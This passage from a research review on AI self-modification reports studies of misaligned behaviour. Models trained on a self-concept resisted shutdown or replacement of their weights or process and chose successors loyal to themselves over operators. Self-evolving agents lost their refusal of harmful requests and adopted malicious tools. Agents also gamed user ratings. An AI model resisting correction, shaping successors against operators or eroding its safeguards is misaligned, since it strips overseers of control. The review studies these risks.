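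The scores moved towards the middle, and the gap between the best and worst of the six groups shrank by two-thirds. Some of this could be luck, because the highest and lowest of several results tend to be less extreme when someone repeats the experiment. But with fixed values every openness run had scored higher than every conservation run, so luck is unlikely to explain most of it.

The values themselves may not have moved towards the middle. In a preliminary reading, Liang and colleagues found that most of the edited statements had changed from general guidance about how to choose into something more like notes on one specific task. The statements also tended to grow to several times their original length. Nobody tested the edited statements on other tasks.

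The openness agents would have scored higher if they had left their values alone. The conservation agents gained from their edits, but only as measured by task score. An agent that valued caution could have raised its score by making itself bolder and still failed the current-value test. The experiment didn't include a check like Stroganov's, which uses the original values to judge the result.

### A new self-description changes the verdict

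A model's judgement of a modification can change even when nobody has changed its stated values. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers taught models what the word "I" refers to. They wrote 1,200 short dialogues for each of five answers: the model's weights, the process now running, its family of models, its goal, or its preferences. The dialogues explained what would count as the end of that self but expressed no wishes, intentions or value judgements, and another model checked every dialogue for these. The researchers then fine-tuned five open models on each set of dialogues.

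Afterwards, they presented scenarios in which a maintainer proposed to end one of the five things and leave the others as they were. One proposal, for example, was to replace the model's weights and delete every copy of the old ones. The system would work equally well either way. Compared with the original models, the trained ones rejected the proposal that would end their own "self" more often:

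| What the model learned to call itself | Rise in rejections of a proposal to end it |
|---|---|
| The running process | 52 points |
| Its weights | 45 points |
| Its model family | 27 points |
| Its preferences | 24 points |
| Its goal | 8 points |

After the training, rejections fell in 14 of the 20 cases where the proposal threatened something that the model hadn't learned to identify with, so the training didn't make the models resist change in general. Models that identified with their weights also became more willing to be shut down if an identical copy would take over. They approved this 74% of the time, compared with 18% when an unrelated model would take over.

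This is awkward for anyone who wants a model to vet its own training data. An auditor who read these dialogues would have found only dry statements about identity, with no hint of resistance, but training on them changed which later modifications the models said they would accept. Everitt and colleagues excluded such cases from their safety theorem by assuming that utility functions can't assign value to modifications themselves, but these models objected to changes that made no difference to their work.

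The same training affected how the models would configure a more capable successor when asked. In 96% of cases, the original models chose a successor that would follow its operator. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in 41% to 46% of cases, and chose to train the successor as a continuation of themselves about as often. Many also chose to give more weight to training data that would teach the successor their own idea of what it is. If models could act on these choices, an early modification to the judge would shape later judges.

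The models chose from fixed options in invented situations, so the results show only their answers about what they would do. The researchers also trained each version only once.

### Testing instead of predicting

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also describes a program that rewrites itself, but replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a fixed language model to read, write and run code. The agent studies its own results on a set of coding problems, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. The modified agent then attempts the coding problems.

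After 80 rounds, the system's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test based on repairing real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Gains this large are very unlikely to be luck, although picking the best of many agents on the same test inflates scores somewhat. The new features also helped when the researchers tried them with other models and tasks.

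The system archives every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version may lead to a good one later. It usually picks high-scoring agents to develop further, but it can choose any agent in the archive. This worked better than always building on the latest version.

The archive also offers some protection against the growing losses that Tětek and colleagues described, because a bad change leaves the earlier version intact. In their model, each successor replaces the one before, so an agent that installs a bad successor can't go back. People also keep control of the procedure that maintains the archive and picks from it, since the agents can't rewrite it.

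All of this depends on an assumption, stated explicitly by Zhang and colleagues, that an agent with a higher score is better at coding in general and therefore better at rewriting itself. That is reasonable for coding, but an agent's current score may be a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tries to address this by guiding its search with a measure of a whole line of descendants.

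The chance that a trial run catches a failure depends on how common the failure is. Suppose a change makes a model fail badly in 1% of conversations. A tester who ran 14 conversations, about what Claude Opus held per round, would miss the failure 87% of the time, and one who ran three would miss it 97% of the time. A tester would need 299 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the model failed in 10% of conversations, 14 tests would be enough to find the failure 77% of the time. These figures assume that the test conversations resemble the ones in which the model fails.

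### Changes that nobody tested for

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied a coding agent that learns from experience without changing its weights. The agent, built on Qwen's largest coding model, spent three rounds on SWE-bench problems and summarised the strategies that worked. The researchers then put these strategies in its prompt and asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before it had any strategies to 54.4% with them, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

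A coding test of any length would have missed this change in how often the agent refuses harmful requests. Five harmful requests would probably have revealed it, since an agent that refuses 54.4% of the time refuses five in a row only about 5% of the time. Large changes of this kind take few requests to detect once somebody thinks of looking for them.

Shao and colleagues found similar declines in models that change their own weights by inventing problems and training on their attempts to solve them. Every such model they tested became less safe. They tested two of them every ten steps over 200 steps of training and found that the decline was gradual, so a check that compared each version only with the previous one could easily have passed them all. Another agent, trained to operate a computer, at first refused harmful instructions and avoided fraudulent websites, but lost both habits.

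*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that experience gathered only from harmless tasks still makes agents less safe in high-stakes situations. It attributes the problem to the experience's focus on completing tasks. An agent with a memory full of completed tasks may be more likely to carry out the next request, whatever it is.

These comparisons don't always show that self-modification caused the failures. *SEABench* (2026) criticises earlier work for comparing agents before and after they change without tracing particular failures to particular changes, and offers a benchmark designed to do so. The coding agent might have refused less often because its prompt had become long and full of programming advice, whoever had written it. Testing the agent with an unrelated text of the same length, like the placebo Liang and colleagues used, would help settle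 this. The cause matters less to the people who rely on the agent than the fact that it adopted something that made it less safe.

Agents are also poor at rejecting dangerous changes from others. Shao and colleagues had agents search for outside tools to add to themselves, some of which looked useful but contained malicious code. The agents failed to spot and reject these nearly 93% of the time. When agents wrote their own tools and reused them later, the tools could introduce security weaknesses in more than 76% of cases. An agent can read a tool in full before adopting it, so these failures show that agents may miss dangers in a modification even when they don't have to predict the effects of training.

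One response is to measure drift continuously instead of approving changes one at a time. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes an index that combines several signs of drift, such as shifts in the meaning of a model's answers. Its alarm levels are set during a calibration phase. Such a monitor could catch gradual decline if it compared each version with the original, but someone would still have to choose signs that change when behaviour gets worse.

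### Choosing the judge

After a trial run, someone or something has to judge whether the model's behaviour was good. Agents that learn from experience often rely on user feedback for this. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that starts offering refunds nobody asked for because past refunds were followed by good ratings. They also wrote 40 test cases in which an agent's record of past successes pointed towards the wrong action. Leading models took that action in more than 60% of them. In one case, a medical agent that had succeeded before by reassuring people told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply.

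In such cases more testing wouldn't help, because the agent is getting better at what the judge rewards. People can choose a better measure, but they have to know in advance what it should cover. If the system judges its own changes, it can consider anything it notices, but its biases affect its judgment.

Language models acting as judges tend to favour their own output, according to research by Zheng and colleagues that Stroganov cites. That output can fall short of what people expect from each other. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standards. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and that the group grades the models by the standards it expects of its staff.

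This bias probably had little effect on Stroganov's audit, because the same model had written both answers. It matters more when a system must choose between its own rewrite of its instructions and a correction written by its developers. A system that overrates its own work could reject the better version even after a fair trial of both.
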